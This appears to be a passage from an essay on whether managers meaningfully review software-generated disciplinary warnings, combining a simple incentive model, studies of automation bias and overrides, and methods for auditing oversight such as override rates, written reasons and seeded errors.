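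A manager who cancels the picker's warning takes personal responsibility for that decision. If she has another long gap next week, his boss may ask why he let her off. If he approves the warning and it is wrong, the error may go unnoticed, and if someone does notice, it looks like the software's mistake.

### What a check is worth to the manager

A simple model can show how these causes combine. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a share *e* of recommendations is wrong. A check takes *c* minutes and has a probability *r* of revealing an error if there is one. Catching an error is worth *B* to the manager, and overriding costs him *k*. Both are in minutes of his own time, so *B* = 60 means that he would give up an hour to have caught the error. The manager gains from checking only if

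*e* · *r* · (*B* − *k*) > *c*

Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong and a 20-minute check reveals half of the errors. One check in 20 then ends in an override, so the manager spends 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours, for each error he catches. For checking to be worthwhile, *B* − *k* must be worth more than that time. If only 2% of recommendations are wrong, he needs 100 checks to catch one error, and *B* − *k* must be worth more than 2,000 minutes, or over four working days.

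| Situation | *B* − *k* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% wrong, a check reveals half of the errors and takes 20 minutes | 400 minutes |
| The same, but only 2% wrong | 2,000 minutes |
| 10% wrong, but a check reveals only a tenth of the errors because nobody can find the fault log | 2,000 minutes |
| 10% wrong, a check reveals half of the errors but takes 5 minutes because the log is on the screen | 100 minutes |

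Hiding the fault log discourages checking as much as cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% would, but it doesn't spare any employee a wrong warning. A long queue raises *c* because the manager has to give up other work to check. A penalty raises *k*, and if *k* is larger than *B*, he has no reason to check at any error rate. He would then approve even a warning he already knows is wrong.

The model implies that better software can weaken review, leaving employees worse off if the improvement prevents fewer errors than the manager was catching. Suppose *B* − *k* is 500 minutes and the software makes 1,000 recommendations. When 10% are wrong, the manager checks them all, catches 50 of the 100 errors and lets 50 through. The vendor then cuts the error rate to 6%. Checking is now worthwhile only if *B* − *k* exceeds about 667 minutes, so he stops, and all 60 errors take effect. If the vendor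 had cut the rate to 2%, he would also have stopped checking, but only 20 errors would have got through.

*B* is what the manager gains by catching an error, which may be much less than what the employee would lose from it. If a picker loses the equivalent of 5,000 minutes, or about ten days' work, from a wrong warning, a 20-minute check saves her 50 minutes on average even when only 2% of warnings are wrong. The check is therefore worth making, but a manager who values a caught error at 500 minutes gains only 5 minutes from it on average and has little reason to make it.

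### Recruiters with better and worse software

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, develops a related model and tests it on recruiters. In the model, a recruiter can accept the software's judgement of a candidate or make the effort to find out the truth. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 and the effort of examining the candidate subtracts 0.2. If the software leaves the recruiter 70% sure, examining is worth 0.8 and accepting only 0.7, so he examines and is always right. If better software leaves him 90% sure, accepting is worth 0.9, so he accepts and is wrong one time in ten. Accuracy is perfect when the software is useless or infallible, but can be lower in between.

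For the experiment he hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without software or with software that was right about 75%, about 85% or all of the time, and he told them roughly how accurate theirs was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the other 32 counted. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 162 people and 5,184 decisions.

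| Recruiter's software | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The figures for the three groups with software are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters. Recruiters with the 85% software followed it more often than those with the 75% software and spent about 11 seconds less on each application, but not measurably less than recruiters who had no software. So the weaker software made people work harder than usual. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application, barely differed between groups.

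The evidence that better software led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance. The gap is larger on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but its statistical significance is borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result on time. He also notes that the instructions differed in more than the percentages. Recruiters with the 85% software read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read "well" and "some", so it is unclear which part of the instructions mattered.

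Collins also points out that recruiters who used the better software would have been right more often if they had approved everything, which is awkward for anyone who wants recruiters to be more alert. The software was right 85% of the time by itself, but they were right 74% of the time. Even recruiters whose software was always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations, although they had read that it was correct in more than 99% of cases. Their checking made the results worse, a possibility that Dell'Acqua's model excludes by assuming that anyone who makes the effort finds the right answer. But recruiters without software were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

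The experiment also lacked most of the pressures on an area manager. The recruiters had a bonus for accuracy, no penalty for disagreeing, and feedback on their mistakes in practice rounds. If some of them still checked less when the software was better, managers without those advantages probably do too.

### What the incentive model leaves out

The model assumes that managers weigh the effort of a check against what they gain from it, but many do not. A manager may check because he believes that nobody should receive a warning he has not examined, however rarely the software is wrong. He may fear that a dismissed employee will sue and that a lawyer will ask him what he looked at. He also has to work with the picker tomorrow, among colleagues who may know that her scanner broke. One could add all these motives to *B*, but a manager with a strong sense of duty does not reconsider whether to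 check when the error rate falls.

A manager decides whether to check a warning based on the error rate he believes, which may differ from the true one. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a user of AI predictions who chooses how much effort to put into checking them and may overestimate their accuracy. A manager who thinks that 2% of warnings are wrong when the real figure is 10% will skip checks that would have been worth his time. If he never checks, he won't find the errors that would show him his estimate is too low.

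He also doesn't have to treat every recommendation alike. If he knows that the picker hardly ever stops working, a 40-minute gap should surprise him, and he might put the chance of an error in her case at 40%. With *r* and *c* as before, *B* − *k* then needs to exceed only 100 minutes. A manager who knows his team can therefore choose a few cases to check and leave the rest, even when the software is very accurate overall. A human resources office that sees only names and minutes cannot choose cases this way.

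Overriding can also count in a person's favor. In the model in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024), following the algorithm suggests to others that a worker has little ability of his own. He therefore overrides too often, sometimes when his own information is less accurate than the algorithm's. For him *k* is negative, which gives him a reason to override but no reason to check first.

This helps to explain why some managers reject most of what software proposes. IESE, a Spanish business school, reports that managers at a consumer electronics firm overrode their software's recommendations more than 80% of the time. Managers at the clothing chain Zara also often ignored theirs because they were focused on inventory. *Man and machine* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which judges who received a pretrial risk score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Other studies in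 the review found frequent overrides. So unchecked approval is not universal, but frequent overrides do not prove that anyone examined the cases. In one sentencing study in the review, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice.

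## Whether a manager's review catches wrong recommendations

A manager who examines a warning before deciding can still miss an error or cancel a warning that the employee deserved. Suppose software proposes 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are wrong. A manager who catches half of the wrong ones, but also cancels a tenth of the 900 right ones, leaves 50 undeserved warnings in place and drops 90 deserved ones. That makes 140 mistakes, compared with 100 if he had approved everything. Whether his review did any good depends on how much worse an undeserved warning is than a dropped one. If it is twice as bad, his review helps slightly, because counting each undeserved warning as two mistakes gives a total of 190 with review and 200 without.

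To test whether review catches wrong recommendations, a study has to show which recommendations people changed, not only how many. Most studies that try to do this took place in laboratories or online, and in most of those the reviewers did poorly.

### Reviewers who see only what the software sees

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave a forecasting task to 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants read profiles of 20 American high school students and predicted each student's rank in a national maths test. Each profile listed nine facts, such as the student's favourite subject and the family's social and economic status. Participants also received a recommended answer, either from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose the other people's answers to be almost identical to the model's. The recommendation was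 submitted unchanged for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it. Everyone could earn a bonus based on the accuracy of one randomly chosen prediction.

The 184 participants who could adjust the recommendations changed 63% of them, so they were not rubber-stamping. But their final answers were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the people who could adjust nothing. The loss is small, but the way participants treated the worst recommendations is more worrying. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter, which missed the student's true rank by at least 26 percentiles. Participants adjusted 60% of these and 64% of the others. When they did adjust one of the worst recommendations, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles on average, compared with 11.3 for the others.

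The chance to adjust also made people more willing to use the model. They chose it over the human adviser 73% of the time when they could adjust, compared with 66% when they couldn't, and they felt more confident in their answers. An employer that added a review step with the same effects would get more willing users and slightly worse decisions.

The participants had little chance of recognising the large errors because they had the same nine facts as the model, and a model tends to miss badly when the facts are misleading. If a student with an unpromising profile scores near the top, the profile misleads the reader too. A manager who reviews a warning by looking at the 40 idle minutes again is in the same position. But the manager can also ask the picker about them, whereas the participants could not contact the student. The result is therefore strong evidence against relying on a second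 look at the same screen, but it is weak evidence about managers who gather more information.

Other laboratory work supports this. *Man and machine* reports a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people without them, but much less accurately than the algorithm alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews several such experiments and concludes that people typically misjudge when to depart from a recommendation, discounting accurate ones and relying on inaccurate ones.

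A more encouraging recent experiment, *Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025), compares a human manager, an algorithmic manager, and an algorithmic manager with a human overseer. The preliminary finding is that adding the overseer can improve both the decisions and workers' trust. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the improvement, so the finding is hard to compare with the Zurich result. The gain in trust would not by itself show that the overseers caught wrong recommendations, because workers can trust a review that finds no errors.

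### Recommendations that discriminate

Discrimination is often harder to catch than an error caused by a broken scanner, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. If four candidates are equally good and the software proposes two white men, a reviewer has no reason to object. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares many such proposals.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations. They recruited 528 people from an online panel and wrote hiring scenarios for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five men's résumés and choose three for interview. Two candidates were white and two belonged to one other racial group, with all four résumés matched for quality. The fifth candidate's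 experience was for a different job. Each participant completed one scenario without recommendations, one with neutral recommendations, one with a simulated moderate racial bias and one with a simulated severe bias.

Without recommendations, participants filling well-paid jobs chose a white majority about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the simulated AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, which the researchers took from tests of real language models, it favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

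The extreme figures partly reflect the task. Anyone who accepted both recommended candidates necessarily ended up with those candidates' group in the majority. Following the software didn't lower the quality of the selection, so a conscientious person could have used it to break a tie. Participants received a fixed fee, worked for no real employer and never met a candidate. Wilson and colleagues also excluded 345 of 2,300 trials because the participant had picked the unqualified man, so the results describe people who were at least somewhat attentive. But the reviewers' reasons for going along hardly matter for removing bias, because if people use biased software to break ties, the bias determines the outcome of every tie.

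The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research body, ran a test with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained software to predict who would do well. One version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left both out.

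Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair software and 477 had the discriminatory version. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. The researchers told the third group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

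The warning made no difference to how closely people followed the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarises this by saying that overseers are just as likely to follow AI whether or not its makers programmed it to be fair. The professionals followed neither version closely. Even when the software's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use software's advice, and report that they did not observe automation bias.

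The discriminatory software nevertheless changed who was successful. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair software and became a preference for men with the discriminatory software. A reviewer can therefore disagree with software almost half the time and still pass on its bias, because a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices. The fair software did not remove the professionals' bias over nationality.

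The discriminatory recommendations were also not obviously wrong. The discriminatory version predicted performance better, with 91% accuracy for hiring compared with 85% for the fair one, although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of people. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following every recommendation, whichever version they saw. So they had to weigh fairness against their own pay, and the 13 who later gave interviews said they put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. A firm that wants managers to catch discrimination has to tell them that a discriminatory recommendation counts as an error even when the forecast is accurate.

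People do not always pass on the software's bias. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database by hand, software matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' own lists were fairer by gender than the software's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer results. But those recruiters searched for candidates themselves, whereas a manager with a warning on his screen starts from a finished proposal. A list that is fair by gender may also not contain the people who would do the job best.

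### Overrides that make results worse

Managers can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly disagree with the software. Much of the evidence for this comes from real firms, and much of it is older.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms adopted an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. They encouraged recruiters to use the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. Because locations adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed longer, by about 15% according to an earlier abstract of the paper. That mattered to the firms because half of all workers who left did so within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

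The data from after the test was introduced cover 445 recruiters, about 400,000 applicants and 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. They reasoned that if recruiters overruled the test only when they knew something it did not capture, those who made more exceptions should get better hires. Instead, recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when the applicants were similar. They did not seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for more productive workers, since exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour in the firms that recorded it.

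The study lacked data on job offers. This gap is important because a recruiter whose green applicants all declined offers looks as if he overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem but could not remove it. Their result is also an average, and some exceptions were probably excellent, so it does not show that the firms should have banned them all.

Zara's managers often overrode clearance prices recommended by software that had already been tested in an experiment. Caro and Gallien (2011) tried the system in all of Zara's Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, and it raised clearance revenue by about 6%. Zara then rolled it out to other countries, where one manager per country could accept or change each price. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed seven sales campaigns from 2010 to 2013. In the first campaign, managers of countries where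 Zara owned the stores accepted 61.0% of the prices, and managers of franchises accepted 46.4%. Managers often cut prices that the system had proposed to leave alone. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers chose was about 20%.

The managers had an incentive to get prices right, since their pay rose with revenue. But before the software arrived, they had followed a rule of thumb, cutting prices far enough to sell all the stock by the end of the sale, even though revenue can be higher if some stock remains unsold. They kept to the old rule, and the longer an item's stock looked likely to last, the more often they overrode the system. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more often earned less revenue. This finding is a correlation between countries, which may differ in other ways, so the 2008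 experiment is the better reason to think the overrides lost money.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) reviews field studies in which overrides had mixed results. In a 2020 experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, letting merchants override the software's demand forecasts had a negative effect on average. A 2010 study concluded that giving store managers discretion may raise profits, because they know things the system does not.

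UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes the nearest evidence on decisions about employees, an experiment on performance ratings by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys. They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee, using either the rating from an algorithm that scored customer relationships or their own judgement. About 60% used the algorithm's rating when it was high, and about 42% did when it was low. Reluctance to use the low rating was associated with worry about damaging the relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was faulty.

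A manager who wants to keep the peace may drop the warning against the picker with the broken scanner, but he would do the same for a colleague who really had spent 40 minutes on her phone. He also has no reason to question a rating that is too high, because nobody complains about one, although it may cost a better worker a bonus. His overrides would look like active review in the log, and a few of them would be correct.

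### How one review step produces both failures

The same habit can lead a person both to approve recommendations blindly and to override them harmfully. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which found that people who combine their own judgement with an algorithm's rely on the algorithm too much when their own insight is more valuable and too little when it is less valuable.

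Suppose a manager always gives the software and his own impression equal weight. He knows that a picker's scanner broke, so he should ignore the software's flag, but he gives it half the weight and approves a milder warning. The next flag concerns a temporary worker he has never spoken to. His impression of her should count for almost nothing, but he gives it half the weight and cancels a warning she deserved. Telling him to trust the software more would fix the second mistake but worsen the first.

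Whether an override helps or harms therefore depends mainly on what the manager knows that the software does not. *Man and machine* describes a 2025 study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers trained a model that also used the extra information available to the judges, and it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately than the weaker judges'. This suggests, though the study covered few judges, that the better ones had picked out the useful parts of that information while the others responded to something else. The result fits Hoffman and colleagues' study, in which recruiters had information from interviews but still did worse when they overruled the test more often. Extra information helps only if it bears on the decision, and an impression from an interview may not.

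When a manager knows little, his decision depends on the consequences he would face for approving or overriding. The penalties for overriding described earlier push him towards approval. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pressure was to override, because approving a low rating would have meant an awkward conversation. A warehouse manager may feel both pressures, with human resources waiting for the warning and the worker standing in front of him. Which pressure is stronger has no connection with whether the warning is right.

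Even a heavier workload does not make every manager more likely to approve recommendations. At Zara, each additional price category in a product group made managers of company-owned stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the company-store managers, who worked side by side at headquarters, may have felt that they had to prove themselves. Both groups were trying to save effort, the company-store managers by falling back on the old rule of thumb and the franchise managers by leaving more of the work to the software.

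Prejudice can also produce both failures. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who preferred a certain gender or nationality chose accordingly, and did so to the same extent with either kind of software as with none. German and Italian participants tended to prefer their compatriots. A manager who thinks that the picker is lazy may approve a warning against her without asking about the scanner, and cancel an identical one for a friend. The effect can be harsh in criminal justice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention.

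The table shows how these influences would play out for two warnings, one undeserved and one deserved.

| The manager | Undeserved warning | Deserved warning |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what happened and can disagree at little cost | Cancels it | Approves it |
| Knows only what is on the screen and would pay for disagreeing | Approves it | Approves it |
| Knows only what is on the screen and wants to avoid a conflict with the employee | Cancels it | Cancels it |
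| Decides by whether he likes the employee | Cancels it for a friend | Cancels it for a friend |

Only the manager in the first row treats the two warnings differently because one is wrong. The others may approve all warnings, none or some. An employer that only counted overrides could mistake a manager who approves none for its most careful reviewer.

### Real managers and their own staff

None of these studies followed managers reviewing recommendations about people they supervised. The participants in the experiments were students, members of an online panel, professionals judging strangers, or managers rating an invented employee. The field studies of retailers covered prices and forecasts, and those of hiring covered applicants whom the recruiters had at most interviewed. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the recruiters they studied were also unlikely to manage the new workers.

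Research on prisons does include real officials who decide about people in their charge. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Staff see its assessment and press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it predicts will reoffend do so. Some of this agreement may be rubber-stamping, but the 96.8% covers every assessment, and careful staff would also agree very often if most assessments are low-risk ratings that turn out to be right. The 18% matters more for prisoners whom the system marks as dangerous, and the 96.8% does not show how often staff changed those prisoners' ratings.

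A manager's relationship with his own staff could make his review better or worse than the experiments suggest. He knows more than any participant did. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their software to facts the professionals could also see, and Sele and Chugunova gave their participants the same nine facts as the model. This made the comparison clean but removed the main advantage a person on the warehouse floor has over software. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova say the effect of review is likely to depend on the system's reliability and the reviewer's expertise and access to information.

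On the other hand, a manager may like some of his staff and resent others. The managers in Lin and colleagues' experiment worried about their relationship with a fictional employee. With a real one, the worry is probably greater, and so is the temptation to settle an old quarrel. The existing evidence does not show whether a manager's knowledge of his staff or his feelings about them would have more effect.

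There is much more research on judges, but it has problems too. *Man and machine* cites a systematic review that rated the overall strength of the evidence as low because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A study of managers would also need an independent finding of what the right decision was. Courts provide this only in part, for example when a researcher can check whether a defendant returned for trial. A researcher who wanted to know how many wrong disciplinary notices a manager could have stopped at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse would first have to establish which notices were wrong, and the scan records alone cannot show that.

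## How to measure whether a manager's review is real

An employer can study its own managers more closely than outside researchers can, because its software can log every recommendation and what the manager did with it. That log does not show whether the manager examined anything, so the employer also has to find out which recommendations were wrong and which of those the manager stopped.

It needs three rates. The error rate, *e*, is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate, *r*, is the share of wrong recommendations that the manager rejects, and the false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of right ones that he rejects. (In the earlier model of incentives, *r* was the chance that a check reveals an error. Here it also falls when he does not check.) After his review, the error rate among the approved cases is

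(1 − *r*)*e* / [(1 − *r*)*e* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *e*)]

The part before the slash gives the wrong recommendations he lets through, and the part in square brackets gives everything he lets through. If *r* equals *f*, he is as likely to reject a right recommendation as a wrong one. The terms (1 − *r*) and (1 − *f*) then cancel, leaving *e*. Fewer people receive warnings, but each warning is as likely to be wrong as before. His review makes the approved warnings more reliable only if *r* − *f* is above zero.

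Even then, it may do more harm than good. The manager in the previous section who caught half of the wrong warnings and cancelled a tenth of the right ones had an *r* − *f* of 40 percentage points, yet he made more mistakes than he prevented. The total number of mistakes falls only if *re* exceeds *f*(1 − *e*). When 10% of warnings are wrong, *r* must be more than nine times *f*. If the employer thinks an undeserved warning is twice as bad as a dropped one, *r* only has to be more than 4.5 times *f*.

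### The override rate

Suppose software proposes 1,000 warnings a month, of which 100 are wrong, and three managers each review the same 1,000.

| Manager | Overrides | Wrong warnings rejected (*r*) | Right warnings rejected (*f*) | Errors among approved warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 of 100 (18%) | 2 of 900 (0.2%) | 82 of 980 (8.4%) |
| B | 100, at random | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
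| C | 100 | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 900 (3.3%) | 30 of 900 (3.3%) |

Managers B and C have the same override rate, 10%, so a dashboard that counts overrides would show no difference between them. But B chooses his overrides at random, so he cancels 90 deserved warnings and leaves 90 undeserved ones, which is worse than approving everything. Nearly all of Manager A's overrides are justified, though his 2% rate looks like rubber-stamping. An auditor who examined only the overrides would rank A first, even though C catches almost four times as many errors.

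The override rate is more useful when the employer knows the error rate. A manager catches an error only by overriding it, so the share of errors he catches cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. For Manager A, that limit is 2% divided by 10%, or 20%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on how people should supervise AI that writes and tests software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That is a fair conclusion over 1,000 cases but not over 20. If 10% of warnings are wrong, about one in eight runs of 20 contains no errors, and a careful manager would approve every warning in it.

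High override rates are harder to interpret. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, warns that they do not prove good oversight. They may reflect the software more than the manager. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, takes this view in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for those institutions. The checklist states that nobody should put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

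The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like the 96.8% for prison staff in Catalonia, that rate does not measure how many errors the officers caught. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) sensibly treats the number of overrides as a starting point for further investigation.

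### Time per case

The time set aside for reviews can show that a real review was impossible. At 40 seconds a case, reviewing 1,000 warnings a month takes about 11 hours. At 20 minutes a case, it takes about 333 hours, the work of two full-time reviewers. If asking the employee and finding the equipment log takes 20 minutes, an employer that has set aside 11 hours knows before the month begins that its manager will not do this for most warnings. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), similarly calculates that somebody who has to review 100 hundred-page reports a day would need to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

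Review time alone can't show whether a manager's review was real. A manager who recognises that a flagged employee was on leave may need only five seconds, while another may leave a file open for 20 minutes as he deals with a jammed conveyor. The Dutch Data Protection Authority says there is no ideal time per case because it depends on the context. It suggests that employers estimate how long a decision takes by going through the process several times with the reviewers, using made-up data if necessary. This gives the employer a baseline for each kind of case.

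Average and median review times can both hide a sensible way of working. Suppose a manager knows his team, so he spends 10 seconds on each of 900 warnings and 20 minutes on each of the 100 that surprise him. His total is about 36 hours, but his median is 10 seconds, the same as that of a colleague who spends 10 seconds on every warning. The employer should therefore check whether review time varies, and whether the manager spends more of it on warnings that later turn out to be wrong.

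A record of what the reviewer looked up may be more informative than the time spent on the review. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. In all 16 reviews that let an error through, the reviewer had never looked at such a line. But those reviewers were checking written briefs, and the evidence was in the documents. A warehouse manager's best evidence may come from a conversation, which the software does not record unless he writes it down.

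### Judgements recorded before the recommendation

The employer can ask the manager to record his own decision before he sees the software's proposal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer's judgement differs from the machine's. Comparing the record with the final decisions then shows how often he gives way. Suppose a manager disagrees with the software in 40 of 200 cases and adopts its answer in 36 of them. His final override rate is 2%, which on its own could mean that he agrees with the software. The earlier record shows that he disagreed with it in a fifth of the cases and nearly always gave way.

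The manager may have been right to change his mind, since the software might have had better data. The employer has to investigate the 40 disagreements to find out how many times he abandoned a correct judgement. It should examine the 160 cases in which he agreed from the start just as carefully. The Zurich experiment with the nine facts about each student suggests that his agreement adds little if he saw only the idle minutes the software used.

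A manager who opens a queue of employees flagged for warnings already knows that the software has found something against each of them, even if it hides the proposed penalty. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests adding randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. The manager would then have to decide which shift records need an explanation. This is a better test, but he would also examine the records of employees whom nobody suspected of anything. An employer could limit the intrusion by hiding the names, but the manager would then lose most of what he knows about each case.

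### Written reasons

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that employers require a documented reason for agreement as well as disagreement, and audit a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. Many forms ask only for a reason to override. With such a form, Manager A would explain his 20 overrides but none of his 980 approvals, which include all the errors he missed. Such a form also makes overriding more work than approving.

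A good reason contains a fact that was not on the screen and that somebody else can check. "Reviewed, warning appropriate" would fit any employee's file. "She reported the scanner at 14:10 and maintenance replaced it at 14:50" is specific to one employee, and an auditor can check it against the maintenance log. The auditor can count how many reasons contain such a fact and how many of those facts are true.

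A manager's written reasons are better at exposing an empty review than at confirming a real one. Judging them by the quality of the writing would be a mistake, because a careful manager may write badly and a careless one can have a chatbot turn the data on the screen into a persuasive paragraph. Even if the reasons cite a true fact, it may not have influenced the decision, since the manager may have decided first and looked for support afterwards. Written reasons also help whoever handles an appeal see what the manager knew.

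### Reversals on appeal

Appeals bring in evidence that the manager may never have seen. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wants organisations to analyse what happens when people challenge automated decisions. Its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), says that if reviewers regularly change decisions on request, the system itself may have a problem. It also tells organisations to record how the reviewer considered each case.

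Few reversals on appeal are poor evidence that the original approvals were right. Manager A leaves 82 wrong warnings a month in place. If one in ten of those employees appeals and half of the appeals succeed, the employer reverses about four of his 980 approvals, or 0.4%, although 8.4% of them are wrong. Ahn also cautions against reading too much into a small number of appeals. Employees may keep quiet for the reasons described earlier, or may expect the same human resources office to confirm what it approved last week. If the employer makes appealing easier, reversals will probably rise even though the managers' reviews have not changed.

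Appeals also reveal only one of the two kinds of mistake, because workers don't appeal when a manager drops a warning they deserved. If an employer judged managers only by how often their decisions were reversed, a manager who cancelled every warning would get a perfect score.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong recommendation that the employer deliberately places among real ones to test whether reviewers notice it. Because the employer knows the right answer, it can measure the catch rate directly. The EDPS describes a version used in airport security, called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed one. The Dutch Data Protection Authority proposes a similar test called "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately introduces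 misleading data or outputs.

The results are uncertain when the number of seeded errors is small. If a manager catches 6 of 30, his measured catch rate is 20%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the uncertainty of a proportion, runs from roughly 10% to 37%. If his false rejection rate is 10%, his true catch rate could be about the same, which would make him another Manager B, whose catches are luck. A colleague who catches 12 of 30 has an interval of about 25% to 58%, which overlaps with his, so even that gap could be chance. With 60 catches out of 300, the interval shrinks to about 16% to 25%, but no employer could slip 300 false warnings into one manager's work without him noticing. Pooling the results of ten managers with 30 each would give a fairly good estimate for the warehouse's review process, but a poor one for any individual manager.

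A test with only wrong recommendations has another flaw, because a manager who rejects everything scores 30 out of 30. So the employer also needs recommendations it knows are right, to estimate *f*.

Seeded errors may be easier to catch than real ones. *Counting the Bandages* cites research finding that they can overstate detection, and notes the well-known effect that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Seeding makes errors more common. If 20 of 1,000 real warnings are wrong and the employer adds 30 false ones, the error rate rises from 2% to nearly 5%, which may make the manager more alert than usual. The employer also chooses which errors to plant, and a warning for somebody who was on holiday is easier to spot than one caused by a broken scanner. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends separate figures for each type of fault when measuring whether a checker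 shares the blind spots of what it checks, but with ten planted errors of each type, each figure would be very uncertain.

#### False accusations against real employees

A false warning used to test a manager can harm the picker it names, whereas a passenger is no longer under suspicion once the screener learns that the gun in the X-ray image was fictional. If the manager approves the warning, the employer can stop it before it reaches her. But if he reviews it carefully, he walks over and asks her to explain 40 idle minutes that never happened, and she experiences that as an accusation. Even after the employer tells him that the warning was false, he may remember it and read her next real warning with more suspicion.

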